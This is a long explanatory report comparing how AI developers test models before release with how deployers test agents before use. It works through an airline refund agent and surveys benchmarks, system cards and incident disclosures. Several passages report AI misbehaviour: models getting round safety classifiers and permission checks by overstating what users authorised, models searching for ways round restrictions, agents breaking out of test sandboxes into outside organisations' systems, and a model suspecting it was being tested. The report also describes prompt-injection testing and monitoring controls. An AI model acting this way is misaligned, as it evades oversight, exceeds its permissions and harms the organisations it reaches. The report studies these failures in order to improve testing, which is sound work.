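# Shared pre-release tests for AI agents, compared with developers' and deployers' own testing

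## What is being tested when an AI agent is tested

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps, using tools that can change things in the world. It may edit files, send messages, move money or cancel a booking. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, NIST, defines agents similarly in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It says an agent system has at least one generative model and software that gives the model tools, and it is concerned with persistent changes outside the system.

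Most agents are built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that many products use. The company that trained the model tests it before release. The organisation deploying the agent tests again, or should, before its customers use it. The two rounds of testing are rarely alike, partly because they test different things.

Suppose an airline wants an agent to handle its customer-service chat. The agent can look up, change or cancel a booking and issue refunds up to a limit, while larger refunds go to a member of staff. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, used nearly the same case when it asked its community which evaluations they would need to decide whether to launch an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. Customer service is also a good test bed, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), because ordinary conversations reveal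 the failures that matter: wrong information, policy violations, incomplete transactions and misunderstood customers.

### The model, the agent and the deployed system

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three nested objects of testing, and the distinction applies to airlines as well as to militaries.

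The innermost part of an agent is the model, which interprets text and selects the next action. The model cannot issue a refund on its own, for example, because it produces only text, including requests to use tools.

The agent is the model plus its harness, the software that lets the model act (many researchers say "scaffold"). *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness's work into six functions. When an agent handles a refund, for example, the harness turns the booking system's raw reply into something the model can use, selects the instructions, policy clauses and earlier messages that go into the model's input, and controls retries and stopping. It also carries out the tool call, stores what later steps will need, and enforces permissions and budgets. The paper distinguishes between what the model proposes and what the harness executes, which matters for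 testing. If the model proposes a $900 refund and the harness blocks it because the limit is $300, the model has made a mistake but the agent has not. A test of the model alone cannot show whether the block works.

Researchers disagree about how much the harness changes results. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three coding harnesses as their makers ship them, and repeated runs with nothing changed to measure how much scores vary by chance. On their large set of software repairs, which four of the models attempted, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 percentage points. Earlier studies that they cite had reported spreads of 24 and 27 points, but mostly from single runs, and in one of those studies the same harness scored 19.1% or 73.4% depending on how fully the researchers had connected it to the benchmark. Liu and Han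 did find real effects for particular pairings of model and harness. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one model, and 14 points above one of them with another. A developer's score in its own harness is therefore weak evidence about the airline's agent, even if the typical gap is small. The study used coding, spreadsheet and data-analysis tasks, and a customer-service harness with its own tools and refund limits may well make more difference.

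The harness's effect on model rankings also depends on the type of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well the ranking of models holds up when only the harness changes. The reliability score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, with wide uncertainty around both. When reliability is low, swapping the harness can change which model looks best. The paper recommends using several harnesses to learn about a model, and treating the harness as part of what is tested to learn about the system that will be deployed. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, similarly defines an agent as a pair (*m*, *h*) of model and harness, so changing either one makes a different agent.

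The outermost level is the deployed system, which consists of one or more agents and the people, data and organisation around them. For the airline, this includes the staff who approve large refunds, a booking database with some stale records, and customers, a few of whom lie. Richard and colleagues point out that some behaviour emerges only when these parts are combined, so tests of a model or a single agent cannot reveal it. For example, after the agent has been right for months, the staff may start approving whatever it sends them. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's communications regulator, calls this automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed well. The agent's benchmark scores will not show this effect. The plan for ARIA, an evaluation programme at NIST, makes a related distinction between model testing,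 which confirms the capabilities a developer claims, and field testing, which examines good and bad effects under regular use by people.

### Who does the testing, and before what

The three parties that matter most are the developer, which trains and releases the foundation model; the agent builder, which adds instructions, tools and software to make an agent; and the deployer, which uses the agent for its own tasks, with its own data and customers. One firm can have more than one role, since developers sell finished agents and large companies build their own. In the airline's case, the builder is a third firm that sells customer-service software.

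The legal terms do not exactly match these names. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions for the EU's AI Act, defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under their own name. This covers the developer and usually the builder, which the Act calls a "downstream provider" when it integrates a model into a system. It can also cover an airline that commissions an agent under its own brand. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in private life.

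IMDA adds tooling providers, the firms whose software connects an agent to outside systems such as a payment service, to the chain. It also holds that the organisation deploying an agent remains accountable for what the agent does, however many suppliers are involved. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA revised the framework on 20 May 2026, adding practices and case studies, some of them on third-party agents.

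Accountability and knowledge sit in different places. Before the refund agent launches, each party typically holds a different part of the picture:

| Party | What it knows | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model; the results of its own tests, published or not; attacks that have worked against the model | That an airline will let the model refund money; the airline's policy, tools and limits |
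| Agent builder | The instructions, tools and permissions in the harness; which model version the agent calls; how similar agents did for other clients | The model's training; the airline's fraud cases and real customer requests, unless the airline shares them |
| Deployer (the airline) | Its refund rules, and the exceptions staff make in practice; past complaints and fraud; what a wrong refund costs; who takes over when the agent gets stuck | Why the model behaves as it does; tests the developer kept private; often the inside of the builder's harness |

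CAISI evidently considers the gap unresolved. In its request for information, it asked what documentation or data from model developers would help downstream firms assess an agent's security, and which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities.

For the developer, "pre-release" means before the model becomes available to customers, while for the airline it means before the agent goes live, when the model may already have been on sale for months. EU law calls the first event "placing on the market", which is the first making available of a model or system. It calls the second "putting into service", which is the supply of a system for first use by a deployer or for the supplier's own use. One model release can lead to many deployments at airlines, banks and hospitals, and each organisation may have to decide again whether its agent is ready whenever the model, the instructions or the refund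 policy changes.

The decision to field a system is separate from testing it. Richard and colleagues reserve "testing" for generating data and "evaluation" for judging that data against stated criteria, though most of the AI field uses "evaluation" for the test and its grading together. The decision-maker, typically someone outside the test team, then weighs the judgment of the data alongside need, cost and schedule. IMDA recommends a gradual roll-out with monitoring. If the airline starts with one chat in a hundred, it is sensible to count the agent as released from the first conversation in which it can change a real customer's booking.

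### The parts of an agent evaluation

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, gives definitions that work well for any agent. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a *trial*. The *transcript* is the complete record of a trial, including tool calls. The *outcome* is the final state of the environment when the trial ends. A *grader* is the logic that scores some aspect of performance, and it may be ordinary code, another AI model or a person. The *harness* is the one described above, which is different from the "evaluation harness", the infrastructure that runs and records the tests.

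The outcome is the part newcomers most often overlook. An agent can tell a customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An airline that graded only the conversation would pass an agent that promises refunds but never issues them.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a well-known benchmark, shows the parts working together. It includes a simulated airline with 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and a written policy on changes, baggage and refunds. The agent has 13 tools, six of which can alter the database. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never receives. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead. When the conversation ends, the grader checks whether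 the database matches the single correct final state and whether the agent's messages contained the information the customer needed. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

This kind of grading is objective and takes few resources, but it can wrongly pass or fail an agent. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass even if it acted without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires. Anthropic reports that, on a later version of the benchmark, the grader failed its model Opus 4.5 when it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better.

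Grading the transcript as well can close some of the gap. In Anthropic's illustrative refund test, one grader checks that the refund went through and the support ticket is resolved. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and sent a confirmation, and an AI model judges whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. Anthropic advises against checking that an agent followed an exact sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not expect. But some steps in a refund matter in themselves, because an agent that never identifies the caller can pay the right person only by luck.

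Transcripts also expose faults in the test. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions in the policy. Invalid tasks remain even after revisions, according to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same type. The UK's AI Security Institute reads transcripts alongside pass rates partly because bugs can make an agent look weaker than it is. Opus 4.5, for example, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, then 95% after Anthropic fixed grading bugs and ambiguous tasks and switched to a less restrictive harness. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, conclude that a failed task may reflect an unclear specification or a broken harness as easily as a limit of the agent.

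### One success or every success

An agent can succeed at a task in the morning and fail the identical task in the afternoon, because a model's output varies from run to run. Evaluators therefore repeat each task, and they have two ways of adding up the attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that the agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. *Pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that it succeeds on all *k*. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, then:

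- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

If *p* is 90%, an agent has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (pass@4 = 1 − 0.1⁴), but about a 66% chance of succeeding in all four (pass^4 = 0.9⁴).

The relevant figure depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A programmer can have an agent write four versions of a function, run the tests and keep whichever version works, so pass@4 fairly describes that use. The airline can't select among attempts this way, because each of four customers with the same request gets one attempt, and a wrong refund is paid before anyone checks it.

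Evaluators don't know *p* in practice, so they estimate pass^k from recorded trials. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials at a task, Yao and colleagues divide the number of ways to choose *k* trials from the *c* successes by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*, then average the results over all tasks. For one task, nine successes in ten trials give a pass^4 estimate of 126/210, or 60%. The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but Anthropic warns that leftover files or a shared shortage of memory can make several trials fail together.

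An average over tasks can hide whether an agent fails consistently on a few kinds of task or occasionally on all of them. In Yao and colleagues' 2024 experiments, on models now long out of date, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had been 61% reliable on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure is higher because it handled some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. The airline would want to know which pattern its own agent follows, because it can send a few kinds of request that reliably go wrong to its staff, but it can't do this for errors scattered at random across all requests.

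## What model developers test before release

A developer can't see the airline's refund rules, and it sells the same model to many other customers. Before release, it therefore mostly tests what the model could do, whoever uses it, and how the model tends to behave in any agent role.

A system card is a developer's report on its pre-release tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, runs past 200 pages and covers catastrophic risks, cyber abilities, responses to harmful requests, safety as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's own welfare, and general capabilities. Fable and Mythos are two versions of the same model. Fable is on general sale and blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos permits more of that work and is available to vetted organisations. An airline building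 on Claude would normally use Fable, but Anthropic ran many of the tests on Mythos to see the model's underlying abilities.

### Dangerous capabilities and misuse

A model that refuses to give help with making a weapon may still be capable of giving it, and someone may find a way around the refusal. Developers therefore test models both before and after adding safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, calls the early tests "maximal capability evaluations" in its *Issue Brief* on pre-release testing. Testers look for the upper limit of a harmful ability, and may retrain the model, rework its prompts or build it a special harness to find that limit. Later safeguard evaluations measure how much harmful help the model still gives. The Forum also describes uplift studies, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it with,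 say, web search alone. The difference between the groups' results indicates how much the model helps.

Developers judge these results against their own thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and below CB-2, with some uncertainty, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

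The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. Reaching either level adds requirements but does not by itself stop a release. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

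Misuse tests are more routine. Anthropic sends the model harmful requests, singly and over longer conversations. It also sends harmless requests on sensitive subjects to see whether the model refuses too much. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused the harmless requests, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It did better on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, where the company's instructions to the model include safety guidance. The airline's agent will run on its builder's instructions, so it may not get that benefit.

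Anthropic also asks the model to do harmful tasks as an agent, such as writing malicious code or operating a computer for an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate security work but also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran this test without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so the refusal rate describes the model rather than the product that customers buy.

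### How the model behaves as an agent

The agent-specific attack that developers test most visibly is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or, in the airline's case, a document that a customer attaches to a complaint. Anthropic tests it separately for coding, computer use and web browsing, and also brings in outside attackers. Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of such attacks. Models improved quickly over the year. According to *Overview*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), successful injections fell from about 20% for earlier models to near zero, and destructive actions fell from 25% two model generations earlier to 0.8%.

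Anthropic also runs an automated audit to get a broader view of behaviour. According to *Section 4a* of the same third-party guide, the audit of Mythos Preview ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, some of them with working computer tools inside a sandbox (an environment that limits what an agent can reach). With about two sessions per scenario, the audit can reveal a tendency that appears in many settings, but it can't show how consistently the model behaves in any one of them.

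Some of the audit's findings are directly relevant to refunds. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, which is worrying because customers will insist that a supervisor has already approved their refund.

The clearest recent result on out-of-scope actions comes from Anthropic's sandbox test of Claude Mythos 5.2. It deliberately weakened a sandbox, ran its models through scenarios inside it, and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026) reports rates of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos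 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*) also reports the improvement and notes that it comes from controlled tests.

The sandbox was deliberately weak, so the test measures whether a model crosses a boundary when it easily can, and provides little evidence of whether it could defeat a strong one. The drop from 39% is large, but the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is probably meaningless. The 3.1% rate also doesn't predict how often the airline's agent would cross a boundary, because that depends on how often it has such an opportunity and what permissions its builder gave it. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than other recent Claude models, which makes any such rate harder to apply to real use.

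Developers also draw on evidence from their own staff's use of the model. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in each the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, including some in which Claude wrongly submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company found minimal real-world impact, but an airline would fear a similar mistake.

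### Staged reviews and safety cases

In November 2026 OpenAI set out how a model moves from training to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the path into three stages, and a detailed account by a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the checks at each one:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Tests | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
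| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break the isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for real work outside the isolation | Alignment tests, including replays of past coding-agent sessions; tests of how easy the model is to monitor | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and organisations | Further alignment and safety tests; automated attacks; outside testing of the most capable models | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

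The move to internal deployment is a big step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before each move, a safety review must cover both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. Under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic also uses outside testers' findings in its launch decisions. Both companies make the final decision on releasing their own models.

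OpenAI would like these reviews to rest on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them. Richard and colleagues, whose study of military agents appeared above, divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. For example, the claim might be that a model in training can't reach the internet, and the evidence might be that OpenAI's strongest models tried to reach it and failed. The argument would have to show that their attempts cover the routes a model in training might find.

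An incident on 20 September shows how that argument can fail. An agent in training exploited a fault in its environment's network settings and questioned an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control won't shorten the time people take to decide to give that order, which seems to account for most of the delay in September.

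OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the incident, describes full safety cases as still an aspiration. The company doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities and behaviour emerge at each level of capability. For now, it thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback).

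### Why developers do most of this themselves

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. One reason is that the tests use snapshots from different points in training and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, and a developer has good reason to limit how many people handle that version. Another is the need to keep some safety information secret. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of this information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

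Outside testers also have to keep up with frequent releases. Anthropic published system cards on 1 and 22 September and announced another release on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An outside team that had to wait for each finished model would always be late, but it can keep up if the developer gives it early access. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a summary of its own pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 on the day the system card came out.

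It also makes sense to do this testing once, before the model reaches customers. A model that can help make a biological weapon can do so whether the customer is an airline or a bank. Having every customer test for that separately would be wasteful and dangerous, and few of them employ anyone who could do it. This is a reason to test before release, but someone other than the developer could do the testing.

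### The developer picks the tests and the pass mark

The system cards contain plenty of unflattering results, many of which a company that only wanted good publicity would have left out. The harder problem is that the same company chooses the test, sets the threshold and decides whether the result crosses it.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a weapons test in which teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on two demanding scenarios. Most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, though no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged the model still below the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed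 it, as Anthropic had apparently not named one.

Even a numerical threshold leaves room for judgement. Anthropic uses a doubling in the pace of AI development as one marker of AI that automates AI research. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR, working from the private figures, calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as over the threshold. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also list updates to two of the company's own thresholds, for AI research and for novel weapons. Such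 updates may well be sensible as models change, but they make it harder to compare one release with the next.

Outside reviewers can catch weak reasoning in a developer's risk report. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from its models automating research very low. METR, which had seen some non-public material, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This finding leaves open whether the risk was low.

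Developers can also test only for failures they have thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped at a restriction and reported back, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. None of the existing pre-release tests had caught the problem. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, because each step could look acceptable when the sequence did not. It then restored limited access.

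Replaying real use may reveal such surprises before release. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) summarises a method in which OpenAI gives past conversations to a candidate model and observes its behaviour, simulating tool calls where the model would act as an agent. OpenAI found that this improved its estimates of how often bad behaviour would occur after launch. However, the conversations come from OpenAI's own products, so they might not represent unusual deployments well.

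### When agents left the test environment

In 2026 testing caused harm. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

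The disclosure led Anthropic to search its records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, which the first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. The same outside partner had built the evaluation in all four cases. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

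The two companies' cases therefore point to different faults. OpenAI's models got past working controls, while Anthropic's models acted on false information about where they were. Meta has disclosed similar incidents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported one in its own testing of Mythos 5, so having an outside body run the tests does not remove the hazard. Richard and colleagues see the July disclosures as a sign that the field's testing is still largely ad hoc.

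By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). Reuters (December 2026), relaying a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing, which could be a legal obstacle for the Commission. If they are right, the Act would not apply to models when developers run them with the fewest safeguards.

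### Assessors inside the companies

Both companies have since let outside evaluators work on the inside. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, after signing an accord at the White House in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The terms differ:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
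|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff; SecureBio and Accenture on narrower terms | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, almost on a par with Anthropic's own risk team | A secure on-site environment and discussions with employees, within an agreed scope |
| Publication | METR publishes its assessments; Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can request delays |
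| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

春夏冬 (2026) makes the comparison with Anthropic's own risk team in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, and adds that METR's staff also have company hardware and office space. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. Anthropic gives a single evaluator deeper access, while OpenAI spreads the work over four, with rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. METR is an evaluator for both companies, which could make findings about them easier to compare but also leaves much of the outside scrutiny to one small organisation.

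Redaction may matter more than the veto. Brinsa objects that the public received the conclusions of METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research without the evidence. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) includes a related point from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An airline can read METR's conclusions about a model, but it can't rerun an assessment that depended on six METR employees having access to Anthropic's internal tools.

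## What deployers test before putting an agent to work

Even a complete safety assessment from the developer would leave out most of what the airline needs to know. The airline has to find out whether this agent pays the right refunds to the right people when connected to the airline's booking system, and how many of the agent's decisions staff will have to check.

Companies rarely publish how they test an agent before putting it to work. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed practitioners about many more. Fifteen of the 20 agents served other companies, so many of the interviewees were in the position of the airline's software supplier rather than the airline.

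### What teams reported in 2025

Fourteen of the 20 agents were in full production and six were in pilots. They did work such as processing insurance claims, answering HR questions and diagnosing software outages. The survey drew 306 valid responses, and Pan and colleagues based their main results on the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so the figures on evaluation methods come from only 31 answers.

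| Finding | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated without a benchmark | 75% | 20 case studies |
| Had people check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Used a language model as a judge | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Used rule-based checks | 42% | 31 survey answers |
| Compared the agent with a non-agent alternative | 39% | Survey; the share matches 12 of 31 |
| Let the agent take at most ten steps before a person intervened | 68% | 60 survey answers |

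The 15 teams without a benchmark still tested their agents by running two versions side by side on real users (A/B testing), collecting user feedback and monitoring the agent in production. But most of that evidence arrives when the agent is already serving real users. The airline would get it after the agent had paid some wrong refunds.

Respondents could name several methods, and most who used a model as a judge also had people checking. Every interviewed team with a model judge combined the two. The judge scored its confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest.

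The 39% figure is more worrying than it looks, because without a comparison the airline can't tell whether a 3% rate of wrong refunds is better or worse than its call centre's. About a quarter of respondents said no meaningful baseline existed, and some interviewees did have trouble finding one. One HR agent, for instance, replaced a mixture of people and software that was hard to measure as a single system. The airline has less excuse for skipping the comparison, since it can audit a few hundred refunds that its staff handled.

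These percentages are rough. Even if the 31 respondents had been a random sample, the 74% could plausibly be anything from 57% to 86%. The sample was not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through their own networks and through events for people who build agents. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and teams that tested an agent and gave up on it are largely missing. The researchers present the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work and warn against reading them as fixed rates.

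The data are also old for this field. Pan and colleagues collected them between April and November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Models can now work alone for much longer, so the ten-step figure has probably changed. The difficulty of judging the work may have changed less. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) still finds no widely accepted measure of when an agent has been tested enough, and describes practitioners relying on project-specific judgement.

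### From a few checked cases to live customers

Pan and colleagues saw the same pattern in fields as different as HR, infrastructure and data analysis. Teams started with a small "golden" set of questions and expert-approved answers, let people use the agent, and expanded the set with expert review. Huo and colleagues give a checklist that fills in the steps around it. For the refund agent, the two together would look roughly like this:

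1. **Write the acceptance criteria.** The airline decides what the agent must achieve before anyone sees its results. Huo and colleagues recommend separate criteria for correctness, safety and compliance, and rates over many runs instead of a single pass. One criterion might be that the agent never issues a refund above $300 without approval, and another that it gets 98% of eligible refunds right.
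2. **Build the golden set.** Experienced refund staff take, say, 50 past requests and agree on the right outcome for each. Of the five interviewed teams that had built a benchmark, four assembled it from existing material such as logs and support tickets, and one had experts label cases from scratch. This can be slow: two of the 20 teams needed months to collect and label data.
3. **Rehearse the whole job.** The agent runs complete conversations against a copy of the booking system. The testers check its replies and also what it did, including which records it changed and which outside services it called.
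4. **Let staff use it first.** The agent proposes refunds and employees approve or correct them. Interviewed teams often began with internal users because mistakes cost less there and an expert was nearby.
5. **Read the transcripts.** Refund experts and engineers go through a sample together, looking for mistakes that recur. The final answer alone can mislead, because an error at step 7 of a long task may not become visible until step 50.
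6. **Open it to customers gradually.** Each new kind of failure becomes a case in the golden set. The airline also needs a way to switch the agent off and return to the old process.

The method suits organisations that know their work well but have little testing expertise. Its main weakness is that the golden set reflects past requests and the failures someone noticed. Also, if engineers keep adjusting the agent's instructions until it passes the 50 cases, those cases no longer show how well it will handle new ones.

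How quickly a deployer learns of a mistake depends on the work. A coding agent's deployer can usually find out within minutes whether a program compiles and passes its tests. One insurance team in the study learned of errors only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or slow approvals for patients. The airline is in between. A refund of the wrong amount shows up in its database, but a customer whom the agent wrongly turned away may give up without complaining.

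### Restricting the agent

Respondents most often ranked technical performance, including reliability, as their biggest challenge (38% of 29 answers). Their agents were still in use, which Pan and colleagues explain mostly by the limits that teams put on them.

Six of the interviewed teams made their agents read-only. An agent that investigates software outages, for example, writes a report and proposes a fix, and an engineer carries it out. Three teams ran their agents in sandboxes or simulated environments. One of these agents migrates code in a mirrored copy, and the team merges its changes only after automated checks. Another team put its own software between the agent and the production tools, so the agent could reach only the functions the team exposed. One more team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could bypass them when tools or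 documents had conflicting permissions.

In 16 of the 20 cases, the team also fixed the order of tasks in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and it has discretion only within each task. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox. Agents that dealt with outside customers had especially tight restrictions, such as a fixed set of documents to search and mandatory human approval at critical steps. In the survey, 47% of agents took fewer than five steps before a person intervened.

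Restricting an agent can take a deployer less work than testing it. Before an airline can trust an agent to issue refunds by itself, it needs evidence about rare and expensive mistakes, and collecting it may take thousands of conversations. If the agent can only draft refunds for staff to approve, the airline needs much less evidence, because the agent can't pay anyone. The airline still has to test the restriction, including whether staff read what they approve.

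Good results under tight limits are weak evidence for loosening them. After six months of accurate drafts, with staff making corrections where necessary, the airline knows how often the drafts were right, but not how the agent would behave if it could pay refunds itself and customers learned that no person was checking. When the airline raises the agent's refund limit, it should treat the agent as new and test it again.

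### Choosing how much human review to buy

Human review is usually the largest restriction and often the most expensive. Deployers tend to set its level by intuition. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate it. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. Most of the authors work at Scale AI, which sells AI data and evaluation services and stands to gain if businesses decide they need this sort of testing.

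The method has three phases. First, the agent works through a sample of the deployer's cases, and the deployer's standard determines which results count as successes. Second, the evaluators use part of the sample to choose a rule for sending work to a person, picking the cheapest one that meets a reliability target. Third, they freeze the rule and test it on cases they didn't use to choose it. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of the estimated range for reliability reaches the target.

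The simplest rule uses a threshold. The agent states how confident it is in each result, and anything below the threshold goes to a reviewer. The reliability of the agent and reviewers together is then

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

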